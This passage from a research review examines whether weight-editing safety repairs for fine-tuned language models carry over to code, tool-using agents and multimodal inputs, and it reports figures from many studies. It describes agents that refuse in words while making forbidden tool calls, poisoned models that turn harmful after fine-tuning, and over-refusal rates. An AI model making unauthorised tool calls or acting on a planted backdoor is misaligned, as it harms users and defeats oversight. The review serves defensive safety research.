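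Their networks also transferred to new domains. When they left academic subjects, biomedicine or chemistry out of the training data, the unsafe-response rate in the missing domain rose by 0.7 to 6.7 points, depending on the model, as scored by one of their judges. For code, the only direct evidence comes from a coding adapter for Gemma-2-9B, one of 14 adapters they downloaded from a public site. The repair lowered its rate of harmful answers from 69 to 49 percent. This 29 percent relative reduction matches the figure for all 14 adapters together, so code did not appear unusually hard to repair. But this was a single adapter, tested on general misuse requests.

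### Safety and cyber scores after RESTA

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, came closer to testing harmful requests about code. They compared three repairs on eight public models from the Llama-3.2-1B family. One was RESTA, with a single vector at the usual strength of 0.5. Another was SafetyLock, which steers activations while the model runs and so isn't a weight edit. The third was their own Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), which changes selected weight matrices:

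$$W' = W + \lambda\, v\, v^\top W$$

Here $v$ is a unit-length refusal direction taken from the aligned model. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the edit increases the component of the matrix's output along $v$ by 20 percent.

They scored the models on four scales from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The Safety scale averages five sets of prompts: three of harmful requests and jailbreaks, one of general misuse, and one of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in other text. The Cyber scale also averages five sets, covering abuse of a code interpreter, attacks on computer systems, known hacking tactics, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and requests to run risky code. The third scale measures how often a model accepts harmless requests, and the fourth measures general knowledge and reasoning.

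| | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Eight models, unrepaired | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| With SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

RESTA raised the Safety score by 5.9 points and the Cyber score by 2.2. The models had lost almost the same number of points on both, so RESTA recovered about 120 percent of the loss on Safety and 46 percent on Cyber. If these figures are taken at face value, RESTA's repair carried over only partly to cyber misuse.

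Most of the Cyber safety loss that RESTA appears to leave unrepaired comes from a model that was never aligned. One of the eight "fine-tuned" models is actually the unaligned base model, which scored 34.5 points below the aligned original on Cyber. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of the other seven by an average of only 0.6 points on Cyber, compared with 3.1 on Safety.

Disagreement among the judges is a bigger problem. Han and Takahashi took a majority vote among three language models, which all agreed on only 22.4 percent of the answers they checked. Three judges choosing between two labels at random would all agree 25 percent of the time. Han and Takahashi also rescored SDA's results on six of the eight models, using one judge at a time. The Safety gain was 12.1 points with one judge and −0.1 with each of the other two, while the Cyber gain ranged from −1.7 to 5.6. They also checked some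 labels against a separate AI judge, which matched the majority on 79 percent of answers to HarmBench, one of the Safety sets, but on only 52.5 percent of answers to CySecBench, one of the Cyber sets.

They did not rescore RESTA this way or give a margin of error for its gains. The choice of judge can move SDA's Safety gain by 12 points, so the 3.7-point difference between RESTA's two gains may be noise. SDA's results also differed by model. It gained less on Cyber than on Safety with the small Llama models, but more on Cyber with Qwen3-1.7B (9.0 against 3.5 points) and Llama-3.1-8B (3.9 against 1.3).

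Four of the models that Han and Takahashi repaired with SDA were code-tuned. Each model's average across four scores changed little, by −2.8, −2.0, +0.1 and +0.1 points. Two of the models, Sushi-Coder and LeetCoder, had lost at least 13 points on both Safety and Cyber before the repair, so there was much to recover. The averages may hide some safety gains that were offset by losses on other scores. Even so, these results are much less encouraging for code-tuned models than EnchTable's.

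### What a refusal score misses in code

Even with perfect judges, the Cyber scale would not show whether a model writes malicious programs that work. For four of its five sets, the judges read only the model's answer and labelled it a refusal or an acceptance, without running any code. An answer labelled an acceptance could contain a working attack, a program that crashes, or a vague paragraph about security. In one case the majority labelled an answer a refusal although it opened with a heading about making an attack more efficient. RedCode, the source of the requests to run risky code, also includes tasks that ask a model to write code, but Han and Takahashi left those out.

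Refusal scores are even less suited to measuring insecure code, because a model can write it in response to a harmless request. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that looks up a customer by name in a database, and the model writes one that pastes the name directly into the database command. The function works for ordinary names, but an attacker can type part of a command instead of a name and read or delete other customers' records. The request was harmless, so refusing it would have been over-refusal. A model that refused all of 100 harmful requests but wrote a vulnerable function in 40 of 100 ordinary tasks would have the same refusal score as a model that refused the same requests and wrote no vulnerable functions.

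Wu and colleagues, Arazzi and colleagues, and Han and Takahashi did not check the restored models' programs for malicious functions or security flaws. There is little reason to expect their repairs to remove such flaws. Wu and colleagues, for example, built their safety vector from harmful questions and answers, which teach a model when to refuse but not how to handle a customer's name safely. RESTA weakened the code model's programming skill, and a repair that does this could also make the model's code less secure. Wu and colleagues' programming tests might not reveal the problem, because they check whether a program gives the right output, and the vulnerable lookup function gives the right output.

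To measure the effect, researchers would have to give the original, fine-tuned and restored models a set of ordinary programming tasks and check every program they write for security flaws. To test for malicious code, they would have to give the same three models harmful programming requests and run the resulting code in isolation to see whether it works.

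## Models that act through tools

Many language models can now run programs themselves, so a harmful program can take effect without a person running it. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. The developer lists each tool's name, purpose and arguments in the prompt. The model calls a tool by writing its name and filling in the arguments. Other software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then calls another tool or replies to the user.

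Refusal learned in chat may not carry over to tool calls. Safety training mostly teaches a model to write a refusal, but an agent can make a harmful call, such as a payment, before it writes anything to the user, and an apology afterward doesn't reverse it. Tool descriptions also make the prompt look different from the chat prompts on which the model learned to refuse.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

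Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools. They tested five open models and used fixed rules to check each tool call for problems such as a missing approval. The models refused 44 to 76 percent of the requests in chat. When given tools, they made an unsafe call on 10 to 52 percent of the requests they had refused in chat. The same rules flagged at most 3.4 percent of runs on benign requests, so false alarms can't explain the gap. Wording might explain some of it, because the tool versions specified which tools to use.

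The lowest figure, 10 percent for Command R 7B, is weak evidence of safety because the model rarely used its tools. It called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40 percent of benign requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama-3.1-70B.

A model can refuse a request and still make forbidden tool calls in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools and requests for protected data. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it called the tools that look up and export clinical data. All six sometimes refused in their final message after making a forbidden call. They did so 219 times even when the system prompt told them to check that each action was authorised.

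A weaker refusal signal is part of the explanation. In four of the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, activations along the refusal direction were lower with tools than in chat. Restoring them to their chat level prevented 13 to 90 percent of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model made no call at all rather than a safer one. Stronger steering nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed benign tool use or garbled the output. A weight edit that strengthens the same direction could easily have the same side effects.

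### How tool descriptions weaken the refusal signal

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, looked for the part of an agent's prompt that makes a model refuse harmful requests less often. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 58 percent of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3 percent of the same requests as an agent. They then computed a refusal direction from chat prompts and scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. The table shows how well this score separated harmful from benign requests in three models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

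| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plus a description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Plus tool descriptions | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same, with descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same, with nonsense words in the original format | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

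Adding the tool descriptions lowered the separation most in every model. Chat prompts padded to the same length scored at least 0.867, so length was not the main cause. Developers usually write tool descriptions as schemas, a structured format with brackets and labelled fields. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text restored 51 to 78 percent of the lost separation. Keeping the schema but replacing the words with nonsense made little difference. The format evidently matters more than the meaning. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn during tool training to associate schemas with taking action.

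They also tested the effect causally in Llama by subtracting the average activation change that the schema format produces. Refusals rose from 5 to 47.5 percent and harmful calls fell from 95 to 45 percent. When they subtracted twice as much, 77.5 percent of the outputs were unusable. The test was probably small, perhaps 40 requests, since every percentage is a multiple of 2.5.

These results weaken the main reason to expect a small weight edit to work, which is that fine-tuned models still encode whether a chat request is harmful. In agent prompts, that signal is weaker than in chat even before fine-tuning.

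### AgentHarm

AgentHarm is a widely used benchmark for agents, with 176 harmful tasks and 176 similar harmless ones in 11 categories. When Pan and colleagues ran it without safeguards, Llama-3.1-8B refused 5 percent of the harmful tasks, Qwen3-8B 11 percent, GPT-5.4-mini 39 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash 40 percent. Asking each model to judge the request first, with the tools described in plain text, raised the average refusal rate from 23.8 to 70.6 percent. The average reached only 45 percent when the tool schema was left in place during that check.

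The benchmark scores refusal separately from how much of the harmful task an agent completes, and the two can differ widely. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks when run as plain agents, but GPT-4o scored 0.31 for harm and GPT-5 scored 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding safety instructions and a refusal tool raised both models' refusal rates above 90 percent, but they also refused 19 and 24 percent of the harmless tasks.

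Cartagena and Teixeira point out that separate scores for refusal and completion still don't show whether an agent did both on the same task. An agent that refuses half the tasks and completes half might be refusing some and completing the others, or it might be completing tasks and then refusing those same tasks.

Neither of the studies that ran AgentHarm tested a model whose safety had been restored by editing its weights. Pan and colleagues changed only the prompts. Agarwal and colleagues trained open models, but with reinforcement learning, which halved the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.18 to 0.09.

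### Tools that only look at images

Tools that can't do damage themselves can still weaken refusal. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, asked 11 models harmful questions about images, with and without tools for zooming, labelling objects, reading text and running code. With tools, all 11 failed to refuse more often. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points, ranging from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. In a separate test of Gemini 3 Flash, Google's version with built-in image tools failed to refuse 15.2 points more often than the ordinary version.

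The tools' output seems to matter little. A fake zoom tool that always returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2 and 34.0 percent). Takehi and colleagues suspect that failures occur because a long run of tool calls leaves the original request too far back in the context. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6 percent. Among requests that the models had refused without tools, failures also became more common as the number of calls rose, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that is going to refuse anyway would probably make few calls.

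These results mean that a repair could pass a test with images and still leave a safety gap once the model has tools, though the researchers did not test a weight edit.

### Fine-tuning on agent tasks

All of these gaps appear in models as their developers released them. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) measured how much less safe an agent becomes after fine-tuning on harmless tasks. They fine-tuned three open models on web browsing and, separately, those three models plus two closed ones on coding. They tested the web agents on WebDojo, a benchmark they built, and the coding agents on RedCode-Exec, which asks an agent to run risky code. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each model completed and refused, before and after fine-tuning.

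| Model | Web: completed | Web: refused | Code: completed | Code: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. On the web tasks, though, Qwen and GLM also refused slightly more often, so a test that counted only refusals would have rated them safer. (The web percentages match a set of only 63 tasks, so the small changes in refusal could be chance.)

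Much of the increase on harmful web tasks probably came from greater skill rather than lost safety. Before fine-tuning, Qwen neither refused nor completed 83 percent of these tasks, apparently because it was failing at them. Afterwards, that share fell to 30 percent. But Llama's refusals fell sharply, and refusals fell in all five coding agents, so fine-tuning also damaged safety.

If researchers calculated the recovery fraction from completed harmful tasks, a repair that made Qwen bad at browsing again would appear to restore all of its lost safety. A fair test of a repaired agent therefore has to include harmless tasks too.

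Hahm and colleagues proposed a remedy called PING, which adds text to the start of the agent's response instead of editing the weights. It builds on the finding that refusal depends heavily on an answer's first few tokens. Starting every response with "I can't" made the fine-tuned Llama refuse all the harmful web tasks, but it also cut success on harmless ones from 22.4 to 10.3 percent. PING uses another language model to propose prefixes and keeps the one that best balances refusing harmful tasks with completing harmless ones. It raised refusal of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 points on the web and 44.6 in code, while success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8 points.

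### Training on chat refusals, testing on tool calls

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) came closest to testing whether safety added in chat carries over to tool use. The researchers gave seven open models a single tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a real page on the topic, and the model had to choose whether to call the tool without having seen the page. As a control, the researchers asked the models to summarise the same pages.

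For each model, they trained a LoRA adapter on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. The training data contained no tools and none of the 296 test requests. They then added the adapter's update to the model's weights, much as delta re-injection adds a safety vector. But they trained each update on the model that received it, and had not first damaged that model's safety by fine-tuning. The experiment therefore tests whether safety learned in chat transfers to tool use, but not whether a repair restores lost safety.

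The table shows how often the models fetched the page before and after this training. The last column gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to a harmful final answer before training.

| Model | Fetches, harmful requests | Fetches, page summaries | Harmful final answers, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 → 50.7 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 42.2 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 → 29.7 | 99.7 → 94.9 | 69.6 |
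| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 → 28.4 | 100.0 → 95.9 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 → 28.0 | 100.0 → 80.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 → 99.0 | 99.3 → 100.0 | 55.7 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 → 0.0 | 95.3 → 0.0 | 67.2 |

In the first three models, refusals learned only in chat prevented many harmful fetches and left page summaries almost unaffected. This is good evidence that safety learned in chat can carry over to tool calls, although these models still fetched the page for 28 to 51 percent of the harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B fetched pages less often for harmless summaries as well.

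The other three models broke. Qwen produced repeated tool-call symbols, and Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool. Nawal and colleagues reasonably exclude these models when they judge transfer, but a developer who applied the recipe to all seven would have broken three of them. The study used one recipe and one random seed, so the failures may be due more to the training settings than to the models.

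Page summaries are also an easy control, because they look nothing like harmful requests. Before training, six of the seven models fetched the page for at least 99.7 percent of protective or educational requests on the same harmful topics. Repeating those requests after training would have been a better test of over-refusal.

The tool only reads pages, so any harm lies in the final answer. Before training, 74.5 percent of answers after a fetch were harmful, averaged across the models. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 percent of harmful requests but still gave harmful answers to 67.2 percent, mostly without fetching the page.

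The researchers report how often the trained models called tools, but not whether their final answers were harmful. If Mistral-Nemo's remaining fetches led to harmful answers 86.8 percent of the time, as they did before training, about 25 percent of the harmful requests would still get a harmful answer. The true figure could be lower if training also made the model refuse after reading the page, or higher if the model sometimes answered from memory without fetching a page.

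Two further results suggest caution about repairs based on chat refusals. Before training, a written refusal accompanied 33.6 percent of the harmful fetches. Steering activations along a refusal direction found without tools reduced harmful fetches by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo but increased them by 11.9 in Qwen, so the same kind of edit could make some agents less safe.

### SafeDelta on poisoned agents

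Among these studies, only *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) repaired fine-tuned models by editing their weights and then measured what the models did with tools. The tests of RESTA, Safe LoRA, EnchTable and merging described earlier all scored written answers.

Lee and colleagues studied poisoned models, which an attacker trains to behave safely when released but to turn harmful once someone fine-tunes them on ordinary data. They compared their own defence with several baselines, including SafeDelta, a repair that adjusts the weight changes after fine-tuning to keep the estimated loss of safety within a set limit.

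They tested chat models with written harmful requests. They tested whether language agents made harmful tool calls, for example by following instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output. For multimodal agents, which work from screenshots, they counted harmful actions such as entering personal information on a phishing page. The harm columns in the table give the percentage of harmful answers or actions. For the agents, this is an average over two benchmarks. The last two columns compare the fine-tuned model with the version repaired by SafeDelta.

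| Setting | Model | Harm: released | Harm: fine-tuned | Harm: SafeDelta | Task score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 92.5 | 4.0 | 61.6 → 48.1 | 3.2 → 14.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 61.5 | 0.5 | 72.5 → 59.1 | 0.8 → 14.4 |
| | OLMo-3-7B | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 68.9 → 79.9 | 4.0 → 14.8 |
| Tool calls | Qwen3-4B | 14.0 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 85.9 → 85.4 | Not measured |
| | Granite-4.2-8B | 13.2 | 90.2 | 69.7 | 73.5 → 73.5 | Not measured |
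| Screen actions | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.3 | 80.3 | 80.7 | 70.0 → 70.8 | Not measured |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.3 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 67.7 → 67.8 | Not measured |

In chat, SafeDelta recovered at least 99 percent of the lost safety, and over-refusal rose only to roughly the released models' level of 11 to 19 percent. In the agents, it recovered 27 percent of the lost safety for Granite and 5 percent or less for the others. Granite's improvement came entirely from one benchmark, where the rate of harmful actions fell from 83 to 42 percent. The rate on the other benchmark stayed at 97.3 percent.

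The researchers poisoned, fine-tuned and repaired separate models for each setting, so the experiment didn't test whether SafeDelta's chat safety transfers to tools. SafeDelta failed on the agents even though the researchers gave it 50 examples of agent behaviour to estimate the loss of safety from. The researchers' own defence, which adds a penalty during fine-tuning, kept average harmful actions at or below 14.2 percent in all four agents.

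SafeDelta may have changed too little in the agents. In chat, the repaired Qwen3-4B scored 59.1 percent in maths, the same as the clean model before any poisoning or fine-tuning, so the repair had probably undone most of what the model learned from fine-tuning. In the agents, the repair hardly changed task scores. Their fine-tuning had also been much lighter, at 100 steps compared with 2,000 in chat, and such a small update may have fallen within SafeDelta's budget. Lee and colleagues varied the strength of their own defence but not SafeDelta's, so a stricter budget might have worked better.

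## Models that take images

The screen-reading agents that SafeDelta mostly failed to repair are vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Developers usually build one by adding two networks to an existing language model. The first, a vision encoder, turns an image into a list of vectors. The second, a small network called a projector, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them alongside the text.

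The widely used LLaVA recipe trains these parts in two stages. Developers first train only the projector, which leaves the language model unchanged. They then train the projector and the language model together on questions and answers about images. This second stage changes all of the language model's weights, including those that produce refusals, so it can weaken safety as other fine-tuning does.

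Images also create a safety problem that fine-tuning did not cause. The original language model learned to refuse harmful text requests but could not take images, so it has no unsafe-response rate on image prompts, and the recovery fraction is undefined for them. A repair that fully restored the original's safety on text could still leave the model unsafe with images.

### Safety lost to safe training data

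In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (October 2024), Lee, Kim and colleagues (not the team that tested SafeDelta) applied the LLaVA recipe to Llama-2-7B-Chat. They first removed any training example whose text or image an automatic filter flagged as unsafe. The model's unsafe-response rate still rose from 10.4 to 54.4 percent on text-only prompts, and it was 96.2 percent on prompts with images. Its average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and languages stayed at 51.4 percent, so the training had not damaged the model generally.

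The text-only average mostly reflects WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that includes disguised harmful requests. The rate rose from 10.9 to 58.1 percent on WildJailbreak and from 6.5 to 26.2 percent on SorryBench, another set of unsafe requests. The model also became less likely to refuse harmless questions. The questions in XSTest sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a Python process. The model refused 68 percent of them before image training and 19.6 percent after.

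Lee and colleagues compared the two models' activations layer by layer on harmful questions to find where the damage occurred. The activations were nearly identical in the first layers, but their cosine similarity was about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in deeper layers. An earlier study had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for refusal. But a change in one layer's output carries into every later layer, so low similarity in a layer doesn't prove that its own weights changed much.

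Freezing layers during image training gave better evidence. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that got unsafe answers and the average score on three image-understanding tests.

| Layers frozen | Text only | With images | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 48.3 |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 made the model safer, and it did not harm image understanding. This is causal evidence that changes in those layers contribute to the loss of safety. They can't be the whole cause, because the text-only rate remained about four times the original's. The benefit was also much smaller with images, at about 6 points compared with 17 for text. (The unfrozen model's rates here differ slightly from the main results, which would put the benefits at about 5 and 13 points.)

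### Three ways an image can be involved

A harmful request may be stated entirely in the text and accompanied by an irrelevant image. For example, a user might ask for malware and attach a photo of a beach. Refusal learned from text is most likely to work in this case, provided the image doesn't interfere with it.

The harm may instead be in the image, where the model has to recognise it. FigStep, one of the benchmarks Lee and colleagues used, puts a harmful written instruction inside a picture and adds harmless text asking the model to complete it. MM-SafetyBench also moves the harmful part of a question into the image.

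Finally, the harm may come only from combining the image and the text. A photo of bleach and ammonia is harmless, and so is the question "Would these clean better if I mixed them?", but answering yes could poison someone. The SIUO benchmark ("safe inputs but unsafe output") tests such cases, which a model could fail even if it recognised every harmful text and every harmful image.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that refusal depends heavily on how a request is worded. The study paired the same unsafe image with either openly harmful text or innocent-sounding text with the same intent. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions had similar activations along an axis for meaning but clearly different ones along an axis for refusal. A repair that strengthens the model's response to harmful words could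 therefore miss the innocent-sounding version.

### Safety training with text and with images

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of making image-trained models safer. They trained the Llama model on VLGuard, a safety dataset with images, either mixing it into the image training or using it afterwards. They also trained a model built from Tulu-2 to prefer safer answers, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They used two sets of pairs, one with only text and one that included images.

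| Model | Unsafe, text only | Unsafe, with images | Refused harmless text | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, image-trained | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Tulu-2, image-trained | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
| Text preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
| Image preferences | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

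Training on text preferences cut unsafe answers by 37 percent on text prompts but only 5 percent on image prompts. On the SIUO benchmark, the rate of unsafe answers stayed at 91 percent. This suggests that safety learned from text alone may have little effect on image prompts, although the researchers trained the model rather than adding a safety vector.

Safety training with images did not always carry over to text either. Mixing VLGuard into the image training cut unsafe answers on two image benchmarks, to 0.4 percent on MM-SafetyBench and to none on FigStep. The model still gave unsafe answers to 44.8 percent of text-only prompts and to 39.5 percent of prompts in SIUO, another image benchmark.

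Training on VLGuard afterwards restored safety on both text and images but made the model refuse most of the harmless questions in XSTest. Its average score for image understanding also fell, mostly because it scored 2 percent on one of the three tests. Random guessing between that test's two options would get about half right, so the model was probably refusing or answering in the wrong format. It lost only 3 to 5 points on the other two tests.

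### The merge

Lee and colleagues then merged two versions of the image-trained Llama model. The safe version had been trained on VLGuard after its image training, and the other had extra training on conversations about images. They averaged the two sets of weights, counting the safe version for 40 percent and the conversational one for 60 percent.

It gave unsafe answers to 0.31 percent of text-only prompts and 0.72 percent of image prompts, and scored 61.6 percent on image understanding. The text-only result is a recovery fraction of 123 percent relative to the image-trained Llama. Judged by residual rates, it covered text and images almost equally.

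The researchers repeated the experiment with Vicuna, another language model, and reported the results for both parents.

| Vicuna model | Unsafe, text only | Unsafe, with images | Refused harmless text | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational parent | 57.6 | 93.1 | 24.7 | 61.9 |
| Safe parent | 1.0 | 1.1 | 92.8 | 39.9 |
| Merged | 0.8 | 1.1 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

If behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, a 40:60 merge would have unsafe-response rates of about 35 percent on text and 56 percent with images. Assuming the Vicuna merge used the same ratio, it was far safer than that, and it also refused fewer harmless questions than proportional change would predict. Refusal in these models is not linear in the weights, so merging may not necessarily recover the same share of safety in every setting. Both unsafe-response rates may have been low simply because a 40 percent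 share of the safe parent's weights was more than enough.

The merge recovered less than half of the image understanding that the safe Vicuna model lacked compared with its conversational parent, so other models may not match the near-complete recovery in the Llama model. Lee and colleagues also chose the 40:60 ratio using the same safety and image-understanding benchmarks on which they reported the results, which probably makes the ratio look slightly better than it is.

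Other merging methods worked about as well for Llama. With TIES, the merged model gave unsafe responses to 0.37 percent of text prompts and 1.76 percent of prompts with images. With DARE, the rates were 0.93 and 1.37 percent. The choice of safe parent probably mattered more than the merging method, because that parent had already learned to refuse harmful prompts with images. The experiment shows that merging can preserve image safety, but not that a safety vector made from text can create it.

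The image prompts used to test the merged model covered harm in the image and harm from combining the image with the text. No benchmark was designed to pair a fully stated harmful request with an irrelevant image. The merged model's image score is also a single average across benchmarks. Judging by the other models' scores, only about 7 percent of the image prompts came from SIUO, so the merged Llama could have answered roughly 10 percent of the SIUO prompts unsafely and still averaged 0.72 percent unsafe answers overall.

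The way Lee and colleagues judged answers adds to the doubt about SIUO. They gave Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, the text of each prompt and answer. If they did not also give it the image, it had little basis for detecting answers that were dangerous only because of what the image showed.

### Putting the original language model back

Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, tried a merge that needs no safety data. They blended the original Mistral language model back into the language part of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, leaving the vision encoder and projector unchanged. Giving the original model a weight of 0.1 recovered most of the lost language reasoning and improved results on three of five image tasks. Giving it more weight damaged image skills.

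They did not test safety, and the original Mistral model might have had little safety to restore. Repeating the blend with a well-aligned original would test restoration directly, because it uses only the safety the model had before image training. If safety behaved like language reasoning, giving the original a small weight in the blend would restore safety on text requests with little loss of performance. Lee and colleagues' freezing experiment suggests that safety on harmful images would improve much less.

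### Carrying text-based safety over to images

Research from 2025 and 2026 comes close to testing a text-derived safety vector in a vision-language model, but it mostly changes activations or trains selected neurons. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, June 2026) computed refusal directions from text prompts alone and used them to steer five models as they described images. Steering raised the models' refusal rates on unsafe images from between 0.2 and 22.9 percent to between 43.3 and 78.5 percent. The steered models refused at most 10.3 percent of safe images.

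The steering needed a correction for images. Before steering, both safe and unsafe images produced activations that pointed partly along the refusal direction, so strengthening that direction made the models refuse both. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this shared component from randomly coloured images and subtracted it before deciding how far to steer. Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 97.1 percent of unsafe images and 99.2 percent of safe ones.

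This suggests that delta re-injection, which uses a fixed safety vector with no separate correction for images, could cause heavy over-refusal on images at a strength that works well on text. The evidence is indirect, because a safety vector changes many weights and may not act like a single direction in the activations. The test also counted refusing to describe an unsafe image as a success, although describing a violent photo isn't always harmful.

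*SGM* (2025) tests an edit that comes closer to changing weights. The edit adjusts neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B and was learned only from text. It produced the same average harmful rate, 0.06, as an adjustment learned from both images and text. But 161 of its 313 answers were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for the other version. Some of these may have been ordinary short refusals, but the paper concludes that the text-only adjustment suppressed answers too strongly.

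Two studies from July 2026 used images as well as text to find neurons involved in safety. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained about 0.03 percent of each model's parameters on English safety examples with images. They separately tested harmful text with a safe image and harmful images with safe text, in six languages. In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tripled the output of selected neurons while the model ran. Each neuron's output is multiplied by one column of the next weight matrix, so tripling that column instead would have exactly the same effect and make the change permanent.

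The table gives unsafe-response rates before and after each change, with the proportional reduction in brackets. For SafeNexus, the text prompts had no image.

| Study | Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.4 → 5.9 (68%) | 27.7 → 8.1 (71%) |
| | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 14.7 → 2.8 (81%) | 24.0 → 5.9 (75%) |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 26.8 → 5.7 (79%) | 29.8 → 6.1 (80%) |
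| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 1.8 → 0.4 (78%) | 51.2 → 12.2 (76%) |
| | VITA-1.5 | 10.0 → 1.4 (86%) | 46.0 → 17.0 (63%) |
| | MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 10.4 → 8.2 (21%) | 59.4 → 29.4 (51%) |

Proportional gains were not consistently larger on text than on images. The residual rate was higher with images in all six models, mainly because the models started out less safe with images. Both studies started from released models, so neither measured restoration. But they suggest that a small change can improve safety on both text and images if researchers use images to choose or train it. Lee and colleagues' preference training, which used only text, produced the much weaker result on images.

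### Audio and video

Researchers have also tested safety methods on audio and video. *SARSteer* (2025) steers activations to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests. When Yu and colleagues ran it on prompts combining text and audio, it cut Qwen2.5-Omni's unsafe-response rate from 23.2 to 8.2 percent but left VITA's almost unchanged, at 21.8 percent. Tripling the neurons that Yu and colleagues had selected lowered the rates to 8.0 percent for Qwen and 3.2 percent for VITA.

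The same neurons also helped with video, though Yu and colleagues had used no video to find them. On one benchmark's text-and-video prompts, Qwen's unsafe-response rate fell from 33.4 to 16.0 percent and VITA's from 27.8 to 11.4 percent. This is the closest thing to evidence that a fixed weight edit can work on a kind of input its makers did not use.

A method that works on images may not work on video. D'Incà and colleagues' text-derived steering raised InternVL 3.5's refusal rate from 11.2 to 70.4 percent on unsafe images, but only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent on harmful video prompts. In Qwen3-VL, the same method raised refusal of harmful video prompts from 28.8 to 88.2 percent. None of these audio and video experiments used merging or delta re-injection, or repaired a model that had lost its safety in fine-tuning.

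## Projection under adaptive and multi-turn attack

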